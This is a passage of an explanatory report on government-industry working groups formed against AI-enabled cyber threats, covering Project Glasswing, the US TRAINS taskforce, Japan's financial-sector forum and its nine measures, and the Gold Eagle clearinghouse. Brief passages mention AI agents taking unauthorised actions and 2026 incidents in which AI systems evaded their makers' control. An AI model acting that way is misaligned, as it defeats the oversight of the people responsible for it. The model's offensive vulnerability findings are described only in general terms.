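# Government-industry working groups on AI-enabled threats: how they are organised, who sits in them and what they add to response

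## What these groups are and why governments formed them

A government-industry working group on AI-enabled threats is a permanent or temporary body in which public agencies and companies meet under agreed terms to share information about harm that AI systems make easier, faster or cheaper to cause. This includes harm caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, when it acts without permission. Some of these groups are called forums, task forces or clearinghouses. Several governments set one up in 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release publicly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

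The case for these groups is that knowledge of AI-enabled threats is split among several parties. Developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), can test a new model before anyone else has it and then watch how customers use and misuse it. Intelligence agencies know the adversaries, and operators of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and power grids, know their own systems. Ministries hold the legal powers and the money. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) wrote that in the United States a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI, while the private sector lacks expertise in national security. CNAS also expected voluntary sharing between companies and government to fall short as transparency grew more costly for the companies.

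Outsiders tend to underrate what operators know. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks pointed out in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* that repairing the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than running a software update. A developer may learn of a flaw in such a device within hours, but only the operator can say when the device can safely go offline. Someone has to bring developers and operators together, and in the United States that is usually the federal government. The government was badly placed to do this when Mythos Preview appeared, because the administration had cut the staff and funding of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which normally leads such work, and was in litigation with Anthropic over a decision to designate the company a supply chain risk.

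A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is the change that removes it. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a body, usually run by the industry itself, through which members exchange warnings about threats. Response capacity means the people, powers, tools and rehearsed procedures with which a country detects, contains and repairs harm. A hospital with nobody free to install a patch gains little from an early warning, so it makes sense to judge a working group by what its members can do after the meeting. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, made a similar point to Axios about the administration's calls with chief executives. He thought the calls would achieve little unless agency staff followed them up and asked operators how the threats would look in practice.

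### What there is to share

The information that passes through these groups falls into five kinds: capability findings, misuse reports, vulnerabilities, intelligence on attackers, and notices of agent incidents.

A capability finding is a test result about what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos in April 2026 and judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the British minister Liz Kendall quoted the finding in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, along with AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months until recently. Ministries and boards can use such a result to judge how much time they have,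 but not to identify particular machines that need repair.

Misuse reports come from a developer's own monitoring. Suppose a company notices a cluster of accounts using its model to write messages impersonating real bank employees. It can close the accounts, but the people behind them will probably move to another model, and the banks and the police can prepare for them only if the company shares what it saw.

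Vulnerabilities are the most concrete thing to share. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and elsewhere. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD remotely just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it to the system's maintainers, and it had been patched by the time Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described it. For many flaws that were still unpatched, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text of the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it had them when it published the hash.

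Intelligence on attackers covers who is active, what they want and how good their tools are. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* mentions a concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may rapidly catch up with American AI. Intelligence on how far each country has come is likely to rest on sources that an agency will not reveal to a group of companies.

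An agent incident notice reports that an AI agent took harmful or unauthorised action without being directed by a human attacker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) recounts that incidents in 2026, in which AI systems evaded their makers' control, alarmed the US government enough that President Trump asked the leading companies for a voluntary safety pact in September. In an agent incident, the developer is both the witness and the party at fault, so it has a reason to keep quiet that it lacks when it finds a flaw in somebody else's software.

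The five kinds need different handling. A government can publish a capability finding, but publishing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers. Misuse reports may contain customers' data, and intelligence can go only to people with clearance. Much of the disagreement about how to build a working group arises because people have different kinds in mind.

### The events of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected defenders, but not the public, access to the model. The company claimed to have found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-encoding program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.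 The model also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted the owners of important software to repair what they could before then. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that large-scale AI-driven attacks had become more likely that year.

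Most of these figures come from the company, which sells access to the model. However, outsiders can examine the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux because patches now exist for them, and AISI judged the model's offensive ability from its own tests.

In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. No AI developer can do that work alone, because the software belongs to others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, following several weeks of collaboration with the US government and others. In October the company moved the existing members into one tier of a larger programme through which security professionals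 apply for access to its models.

Anthropic, a private company, chose the members of Project Glasswing and set its terms, so the project was not a government working group. Anthropic had briefed CISA and other officials, but Axios found few critical infrastructure security firms in the first rollout and noted a report that the US Treasury was still seeking access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be a better home for the work. A government that wanted a say in who received the model, or in what happened to the findings, had reason to set up its own group.

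The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June, the heads of six of its members' cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement addressed to business leaders. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In context, that sentence is about how soon the models will transform both attack and defence, though the press took it as a forecast of attacks. The agencies gave no date, probability or supporting data.

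The Five Eyes cyber security agencies admitted that their practical advice was familiar: expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, control who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. It had become more urgent because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use by an attacker. The agencies closed by calling the sharing of threat information critical to collective security and urging industry, including vendors, to work together. They created no new body for this purpose, leaving that to national governments. Canada, for example, had already promised in its updated AI strategy to work "proactively" with frontier AI companies to protect critical systems, Global News reported.

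### Groups with companies and groups of officials

Some bodies that deal with AI-enabled threats have companies as members, such as the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and a Japanese forum convened by a sector's regulator. Others consist only of officials. Governments often describe these officials-only bodies in similar language, but they are not working groups in the sense defined above, and their members must get developers' knowledge some other way.

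The US Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is the best documented of these groups. The US AI Safety Institute, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced it on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members: the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy, including ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests for AI models, assess national security risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their remit included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security and conventional military capabilities.

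Companies are involved in TRAINS through its chair, the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. Officials learn about the models this way only because developers agree to supply the information, and the arrangement does not provide for passing the results on to a bank or a water company.

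It is hard to establish what has become of TRAINS since. NIST (2026), a presentation from March of that year, listed nearly the same members as at the founding. Two months later NIST said that more than ten agencies were taking part but did not name the new ones, and some of the growth may come from counting agencies within a department separately. According to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials told the centre that chairs TRAINS in May to take down the announcement of that month's agreements, and in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. The centre continued to test models internally, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judged in July that it had been sidelined. It had strong technical staff, the article said, but nobody in government or industry was legally obliged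 to listen to them.

The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. In November ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year and had been informally asked to report to a White House office. It still produces some work, and NIST lists a set of key practices under the new name for incident readiness and response during the training and evaluation of AI systems. There is no public information on whether TRAINS still meets or what it has found.

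Malaysia's mechanism predates Mythos Preview and was formed over a different concern. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament about it on 8 October 2025, in reply to a question about AI and fraud. It joins seven bodies: the ministries of digital affairs, home affairs and communications, the National Cyber Security Agency, CyberSecurity Malaysia, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, and the Royal Malaysia Police. Bernama's *Cross-ministerial mechanism established to counter weaponised AI threats* (2025) reports that the minister wanted a unit that could issue clear directives in cases of digital fraud, impersonation and large-scale cyber attacks.

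The design is sensible for fraud and impersonation, because the police and the communications regulator do much of the work and both are members. It offers less when a developer in California finds a flaw in a bank's software. The minister named no company as a member, and the government has published no account of what the mechanism has done. Malaysia may fill part of the gap by law. Its National AI Office opened a consultation on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the bill provides for a central AI authority that would work through existing sector bodies. The minister told Bernama that the bill would also introduce a mechanism for reporting AI-related incidents and harm.

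The US Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, falls somewhere between the two types. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, it is led by four officials, headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and its tasks include engagement with infrastructure providers and industry leaders. Companies are therefore consulted, but no developer is known to have a seat. The Force has 120 days to report to the president. According to press accounts collected in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government.

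People who want companies involved still disagree about what the groups are for. Some want a forum under a sector's regulator, some want a clearinghouse for software flaws, and others prefer a classified channel to the intelligence agencies or legal duties to report. They disagree about whether developers tell governments in time, who gets a seat and access to the model, whether sharing speeds up repair, and whether a group formed over one model can handle the next.

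## A forum convened by a sector's regulator

A sector's regulator can usually assemble a working group faster than any other part of government. A banking supervisor already knows which firms matter, who runs security at each and which suppliers they depend on. It can invite the firms without a new law, and a bank has good reason to accept an invitation from the agency that inspects it. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, brought together the heads of the country's three largest banks 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Four weeks later, it asked financial institutions to carry out nine measures.

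A regulator can also tie the discussion to duties that firms already have. In Britain the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in telling firms to plan for the risks of frontier AI in line with existing operational resilience rules. Those rules cover keeping important services running through a disruption, so the authorities could apply them to a new threat without waiting for parliament to legislate. The FSA did something similar with its cybersecurity guidelines for the financial sector. Its request in May was not an order, but unlike the operator of a clearinghouse for software flaws, the FSA can ask a bank at its next inspection why it ignored the request.

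Satsuki Katayama, who is both finance minister and minister for financial services, had another reason for starting with banks. She argued in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) that financial firms are connected to one another and process transactions in real time, so an attack on one can quickly disturb markets and damage confidence in the rest. If she is right, a bank that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention, since much of the damage would fall on others. The supervisor's role is to take that wider damage into account. By Katayama's account, the three big banks said they were already gathering what they could about the threat, but there were limits to what each could find out alone.

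### How Japan put its group together

The Financial Services Agency's *「AI脅威に対する金融分野のサイバーセキュリティ対策強化に関する官民連携会議」の開催* (2026) lists only 14 participants at the meeting on 24 April. Six were from the public side: Katayama and two senior FSA officials, the governor of the Bank of Japan and one of its executive directors, and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office. The other eight came from Mizuho Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, MUFG Bank and Japan Exchange Group, which runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Each of the four sent its head, who could commit money, and the executive in charge of cyber security, who knew what it would buy. No AI developer or IT supplier attended.

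Katayama proposed a practitioner-level working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance, and everyone present agreed. The comparison is generous because Glasswing gives its members access to Mythos, while the Japanese group gives its members a place to talk. In May, the government and the three banks were still trying to obtain access to the model.

The minister acknowledged that she had settled little. When a reporter asked whether the group would look at restricting AI, she doubted that restriction was possible, because a future system might be open to everyone, as Linux is. The same capabilities might also help defenders. She wanted the group to discuss AI and cyber attacks in general, and to meet as events required instead of on a fixed schedule. She also wanted the IT industry to join, because IT companies distribute and install patches.

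By 12 May officials had signed up 36 organisations. Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, that the chair would be Osamu Terai, Mizuho Financial Group's chief information security officer, who had attended the April meeting. The agenda covered what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks, and how to plan for a threat that nobody can fully contain. Katayama expected the US government to contribute information, and the FSA was considering exchanges with other foreign authorities.

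The group first met on 14 May. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) says that the financial industry, IT providers and public bodies are to reach a common understanding of the threats arising from AI and jointly consider how to respond. This one-sentence statement of purpose is the closest thing the group has to published terms of reference, and it does not oblige developers to disclose what they know or banks to follow the group's recommendations.

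| Type of member | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms | 6 | The three large banks, Japan Exchange Group, and two banks with few or no branches, Seven Bank and Rakuten Bank |
| IT companies and AI developers | 12 | Anthropic Japan, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft Japan, Amazon Web Services Japan, IBM Japan, NTT DATA Japan, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, BIPROGY and Nomura Research Institute |
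| Industry associations and related bodies | 14 | Financials ISAC Japan, the bankers', insurers' and securities dealers' associations, and bodies for regional, cooperative and labour banks |
| Public bodies | 4 | Bank of Japan, Ministry of Finance, National Cybersecurity Office and Japan AI Safety Institute |

The FSA acts as secretariat, bringing the number of participants to 37. It lists the American company OpenAI Group PBC as a member, though Reuters described the member as OpenAI's Japanese unit.

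The members in the second row are the group's main strength. Japanese banks commonly outsource system maintenance to IT companies, so a meeting of banks alone would have left out many of the people who install patches. Small banks take part only through their associations, which is probably unavoidable in a group meant to act quickly. The list includes no telecoms carrier, power company or police force.

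Having a banker as chair may make it easier for other banks to speak, but their supervisor is still in the room. A bank that admits to running an unpatched system does so in front of the FSA, which can penalise it and has not said whether members have any protection from that. The FSA doesn't disclose the group's proceedings, citing cyber security. That is reasonable for unpatched flaws, but outsiders therefore cannot tell what Anthropic or OpenAI contributed, or whether they told the banks anything that was not already public.

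### From the draft to the nine measures

On 20 May the group was considering a draft under which banks might shut down their own systems, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. The members were concerned that an attacker could use Mythos to find far more vulnerabilities in a bank's systems than the bank could patch. Jiji reported that the proposal came up at a meeting of the group that day, but the FSA's own papers cite only the 14 May meeting, so the later one may not have been a full session. The group expected to finish its short-term measures by the end of the month.

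The forum finished early. The Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026) is dated 22 May and gives institutions a guideline of about one month to act. The Japanese original, *「フロンティア AIによる脅威変化を踏まえた金融機関等の短期的な対応」に係る要請について* (2026), carries the names of four senior officials from the agency and an executive director of the Bank of Japan, so both the supervisor and the central bank back the request.

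The nine measures are based on the assumption that many vulnerabilities and patches will arrive within a short time, and that a bank cannot hire enough IT staff to deal with them all. Under the first measure, chief executives should therefore take responsibility for the problem themselves and find the money and people. Under the second, they should decide which services come first, giving priority to systems that can be reached from the internet, such as online banking. The third is to clear the backlog on those systems by installing overdue patches, closing unneeded network ports, removing surplus administrator accounts and replacing products that their makers no longer support. The bank should also know exactly what software runs on those systems, so that it can tell at once whether a newly disclosed flaw affects it.

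The fourth and fifth measures concern labour. A bank should move staff from other IT teams and check that its maintenance contracts cover patching, including at night and on holidays. It should also confirm that its suppliers have enough engineers even if several banks need them at once. A single bank can hardly see this shared demand on its own, which shows why a sector-wide group is useful. But having each bank check separately is a weak remedy, because a supplier can truthfully assure each of ten banks that it has the staff to help them and still be unable to help all ten on the same night. The FSA expected shortages and asked banks to prepare by narrowing their priorities and formally accepting the risk of delay. It did not set up a common queue to decide whose systems the engineers would repair first.

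The sixth measure is for banks to choose which flaws to fix based on the danger to their own services. Many rely on a standard severity score from 0 to 10, but attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores. Banks should also consider testing patches less thoroughly before installing them, after weighing the risk that a hasty patch breaks something against the risk of leaving the flaw open. The seventh measure is to use other defences where patching is impossible or slow. One is a virtual patch, a filter in front of a system that blocks traffic exploiting a known flaw. It protects only the route it sits on, and a variant of the attack may get past it.

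The eighth measure is the shutdown option. The ninth is for firms to collect information from bodies such as Financials ISAC Japan and share their own practices with them. This moves much of the continuing exchange to an organisation where banks can talk without their supervisor presiding.

Most of this is ordinary good practice, and the FSA did not claim otherwise. It cited the British AI Security Institute's finding that nobody had yet established whether frontier models could defeat a well-defended system, and concluded that banks should proceed with basic security measures. The group added a short deadline, the attention of chief executives and a list that every bank and supplier could work from at the same time. However, the request sets no date for firms to report back and includes no measure of success.

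### Why a bank might switch itself off

Suppose a regional bank learns on a Friday evening of a serious flaw in its online banking login page. The supplier promises a patch for Monday, but attackers with a capable AI model may have working attack code within hours. The bank can leave the service running and accept the risk, put a virtual patch in front of it, or take it offline until Monday.

Taking the login server offline means that nobody outside can reach the flaw. An attacker cannot use it to steal customers' data, send payments in their names or get into the bank's internal systems. With its records intact, the bank can reopen once it has installed the patch, whereas it might first have to work out which transactions were genuine if an attacker had altered them. The shutdown doesn't repair the flaw, and an attacker may already have got in before it happens.

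The price is a certain outage in exchange for avoiding an uncertain attack. In the simplest version, a bank should shut down when

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds before the patch arrives, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of being offline. If a weekend offline would cost 100 million yen and a successful attack 5 billion (invented figures), shutting down makes sense once *p* exceeds 2 per cent. A bank can estimate *C* quite well and make a fair attempt at *L*. It has very little idea of *p*, which depends on whether anyone has found the flaw, whether the latest models can exploit it and whether attacks have already begun elsewhere. Developers, intelligence agencies and other banks each hold part of the answer, and this is probably the best argument for having them in the same group.

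The formula leaves out the other banks. If 20 of them use the same login software and follow the same rule, all 20 will go offline together. Customers will be annoyed if one bank closes its website, but if 20 do so at once, they may conclude that the banks are in trouble and try to take their money out. That would be the loss of confidence that Katayama wanted to prevent. Publishing the criteria would also be risky, because an attacker who knew them could try to trigger a closure with a convincing false alarm.

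The final text is more cautious than press accounts of the draft might suggest. Top executives should plan for suspension as a contingency option, and the Japanese wording refers to cases in which a bank has no choice but to stop a system itself. The text sets no numerical trigger and gives the FSA no power to order a closure. Each institution sets its own criteria and procedures, and checks that its continuity plans, customer arrangements and emergency contacts would work. The FSA also warned that cutting back on tests would probably cause more accidental outages, so executives should expect some disruption even without an attack.

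Several parties have to agree in advance on how a shutdown would work. Within the bank, the chief executive must decide who may order one at night, since a security officer who needs board approval will lose the hours that the shutdown was supposed to save. Where several banks share a system, or a cloud company runs it, one bank's decision may cut off the others' customers or be impossible to carry out, and the FSA asked for criteria and procedures for those cases too. Its paper does not settle who tells the Bank of Japan and the other banks, in what order, or who decides if one bank wants to shut down a shared system and another wants to keep it running. Individual banks cannot answer those questions alone, and if the working group has answered them, it has not published the result.

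On 18 June, a few days before the one-month guideline ran out, the chair of the banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend services such as cash machines and online banking if advanced AI came to pose a serious threat to the banking system (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026). The chair gave no date, but the warning was still useful because customers who have heard in advance that their bank may close its website as a precaution are less likely to panic when it does.

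Rehearsal is the other way to test the plans. In October the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 approved tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated AI-driven attack to check whether their procedures work. Private banks may join some of them, a Japanese official said in The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, and the authorities will use the results to revise their manuals. A simultaneous shutdown at several banks would be an obvious scenario to test.

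### Singapore, Thailand and Canada

Singapore set up its FAIRS taskforce in October 2026 and expects it to report in the first half of 2027. Japan's group produced its measures within eight days of its first meeting. A longer inquiry can take up matters that Japan's FSA put off, such as automating how banks handle vulnerabilities, which the FSA called a medium- to long-term task. But a longer inquiry also risks the threat changing before it reports. If frontier cyber capabilities double every four months, as the British institute estimates, they could double twice between October and the end of June.

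Thailand instead placed the group it formed in November 2026 under its cyber agency. A cyber agency can bring several sectors together from the start more easily than a banking supervisor can, but it is less likely to know each firm's systems or to have inspectors who will later check what the firm did. The Thai group is only weeks old, so it has no results to compare with Japan's.

Canada already had a standing group, the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which the Bank of Canada created in 2019 and leads. Its founding members were the largest banks, the finance department, the banking supervisor and the operators of important payment and settlement systems. It coordinates the sector's response to serious operational failures, whatever the cause, and runs crisis simulations. Because this work is ongoing, the group has no final report to deliver and no closing date. Japan had to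 build its contacts during the emergency, a weakness the Canadian model avoids because people who have practised together for years will know whom to call during a shutdown. However, AI developers were not among the Canadian group's founding members, so it has to seek out their expertise, whereas Japan's group included Anthropic and OpenAI from its first working meeting.

### What Japan has added since October

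A wave of intrusions in the autumn moved the centre of Japanese policy from the FSA to the prime minister's office. Martins (2026), in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan*, reported that attacks had disrupted more than 20 companies in transport, retail, finance and cloud services. The IT company Macnica had counted 119 attacks by 6 October, 68 per cent of them since July, compared with 86 in all of 2025. The railway company JR East lost 1.67 million email addresses. On 9 October the governing party's cyber security chief, Masaaki Taira, declared a state of emergency in cyberspace, and the party called for a task force on defending against AI.

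There is limited evidence that these attacks were the threat the financial group had prepared for. Government analysts who examined the intrusions often found basic failings, such as unsupported software, missing patches and carelessly run websites, as the digital minister Toshiharu Furukawa explained in Mynavi News' *政府、AIによる脆弱性チェックに20.4億円 サイバー攻撃対策を強化* (2026). The government believes AI lets attackers exploit such gaps faster and on a larger scale. This is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the number of incidents how many of the attackers used AI.

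Jiji Press' *高市首相、能動防御「戦略的に実行」＝不正アクセス、来週にも緊急対策* reports that Japan's new system of "active cyber defence" also began operating in October. Police and the armed forces may now enter an attacker's server and disable it when they detect signs of an attack on telecoms, finance, power or other core infrastructure. The article also reports that the internet company GMO asked the government to use these powers after an attack on servers it rents out for automated currency trading.

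Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gathered the relevant ministers on 26 October and gave them until the following week to produce an emergency package. Her instructions, set out in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026), included several steps that a financial forum cannot take. Ministers were to collect information quickly from victims in every industry they oversee, critical infrastructure or not, and pass it to the National Cybersecurity Office. Furukawa was to bring more security companies into the national cyber council. Ministries were to bring forward checks of their own systems with high-performance AI, with help from Japan's AI Safety Institute.

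The ministers adopted the package on 6 November. It has four parts: basic protection using AI, better collection and analysis of information, a strategic response to attacks, and support for victims. The cabinet released about 10 billion yen from reserves the same day. Of this, 2.04 billion pays for the AI checks of government systems, 3.8 billion goes to the Digital Agency for the systems it runs, and about 4.1 billion pays for police equipment and related work. Furukawa defended the checks by citing a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that OpenAI's AI had reportedly found after earlier methods missed it.

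Much of the package consists of teams. In November, a group of elite testers was to start attacking public and private systems to find weaknesses, and an outreach team at the National Cybersecurity Office was to begin contacting companies at risk. A public-private rescue squad, which will help victims with their first response on request, should follow by the end of the fiscal year in March 2027. Jiji Press' *政府、強制遮断の検討加速＝被害防止へ新チーム* gives these dates. For the most serious attacks, the government plans to send a joint team from the cyber office, the responsible ministry, the police and the armed forces. It is also considering blocking websites that display stolen personal data, which raises a constitutional question about the secrecy of communications.

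The package also includes a goal of closer cooperation with leading AI companies, so that the government receives information about vulnerabilities before publication. Jiji Press' *「サイバー救援隊」創設へ＝政府緊急対策、６日決定* reported this from an outline the day before adoption. The need for such a goal six months later suggests that developers had not been supplying this information in full through the financial group. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026) records that on 6 November Takaichi asked for attacks on core infrastructure operators to be reported to the cyber office within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. She also asked Furukawa to consider amending the law on cyber response, which suggests she was at least considering compulsion, whereas the May request had relied on persuasion.

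The Financial Services Agency (FSA) played a modest part. Its *現下の情勢を踏まえた金融機関利用者へのお願い* (2026), published on the same day as the package, asked bank customers not to click carelessly on links in emails, not to reuse passwords and to report transactions they did not recognise. The agency expected criminals to use the stolen data to write more convincing messages in the names of real companies and public bodies.

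### One sector and everyone else's software

An obvious objection to a regulator's forum is that software and stolen data move between sectors, while the regulator has authority only over its own. In Japan, for example, the car rental company Times Car lost a large number of scanned driving licences, and banks accept images of driving licences as proof of identity. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges Financial Firms to Review Cybersecurity Measures* reports that on 9 October the FSA urged financial firms to check such images thoroughly for irregularities. A bank that had carried out all nine of the May measures could still have faced fraud that began with a breach at a company its supervisor does not oversee.

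Shared technology makes the difficulty worse. The ransomware attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier reportedly led to data leaks at hundreds of businesses. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. If a Japanese bank finds a flaw in a widely used database, hospitals and power companies need to know too, but the group's published purpose does not provide for telling them. Banks also need electricity and telephone lines, and the group has no members from either industry.

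Katayama answered part of this in April. Without dismissing attacks on logistics companies or manufacturers, she said that they had not so far undermined confidence in the financial system, and that supervisors were taking the initiative for the time being and would invite others if it made sense. This justifies beginning with finance, and the government did plan to go further. On 18 May it adopted Project YATA-Shield, which covers operators in 15 sectors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. A summary in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* lists early work in finance followed by extension to other fields. Most of the nine measures would suit a hospital or a railway with little change. Amazon, Microsoft, Fujitsu and Hitachi also have customers far beyond banking, so a patch they prepare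 for a bank may protect others as well.

The reply is good if the extension happens in time, but the autumn's attacks give reason to doubt that it will. Many of the companies attacked had neglected the same things that the FSA had asked banks to fix in May. Either the advice had not reached them or they had not acted on it. On 9 October the industry ministry was still preparing to ask about 1,000 industry groups, including carmakers and retailers, to look for weaknesses in their equipment and systems. Financial firms were attacked too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the forum protected its members.

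Copying the forum into other sectors would also be harder than the plan implies, because it depends on a supervisory relationship that many sectors lack. The FSA can call in the head of a bank, hand over a list and later send inspectors to check what the bank did about it. A car rental company has no supervisor that examines its computer security in that way, and the industry ministry's request to 1,000 associations is a much weaker tool. For companies like these, Japan is relying on the National Cybersecurity Office and its new outreach team, which can offer a warning and some help but cannot make them install a patch.

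## A clearinghouse that sorts and fixes software flaws

Japan's financial forum gave banks a list of actions to take, but its published purpose does not include checking flaws or writing patches. The US administration wants a group to do that work itself. On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a central clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities, removes duplicates, checks the rest and assigns repairs.

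The argument for a clearinghouse starts with shared software, which a forum for one sector struggles to deal with. A single patch to an open-source library (code that anyone can read and reuse) may protect a bank, a hospital and a water company, but if they only talk, each is still waiting for someone else to write it. AI has also made flaws easier to find. Suppose 20 companies run similar models over the same library and find the same flaw. The volunteers who maintain the library have to read 20 differently worded reports to learn that they all describe the same flaw, while nobody may have checked another library. A central desk could read the reports, send the volunteers a single verified one, and direct some of the companies to the neglected code. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be of real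 value "if it is executed well".

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is the main public advocate of the design. He presents it as a partnership, and in the White House's announcement he promised to stand "shoulder to shoulder" with American innovators. Trump opened the executive order that created the clearinghouse by refusing to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) described the result as a strategy of voluntary partnership in place of new prescriptive rules. The administration is betting that companies will share more with a partner than with an inspector, and it has no means of making them share if they don't.

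### What the June order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury Secretary until 2 July to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber agency. The clearinghouse is to find and validate vulnerabilities, coordinate their repair and the distribution of patches, and coordinate scanning so that participants do not search the same code twice. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The White House announced Gold Eagle 12 days after the deadline, but officials described it as already operating, so the Treasury may have formed it on time.

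Trump's order set a 30-day deadline for forming the clearinghouse but none for repairing flaws. It added no new money and relied on funds Congress had already provided, with the White House referring to "existing authorities and resources". Some other provisions could matter just as much to a small operator. CISA had the same 30 days to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and the budget office was to look for existing grants that could support AI vulnerability detection. A separate section covered government review of models before release.

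It is less clear who runs Gold Eagle day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. In August CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse and described Gold Eagle as "a software capability", a much narrower description than the White House had given a month earlier. One reason the Treasury leads is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Moussouris thought it the wrong choice because researchers and software maintainers have spent decades building trust with other bodies and have no such relationship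 with the Treasury.

The White House would not name the companies involved, telling CNN only that they were open-source software partners and infrastructure companies (*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Anthropic has said it would participate. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that Cairncross also listed developers of open-source AI models among the participants. That may be a slip, since the other accounts refer to open-source software, but outsiders cannot confirm this without a list of members.

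### One flaw from discovery to repair

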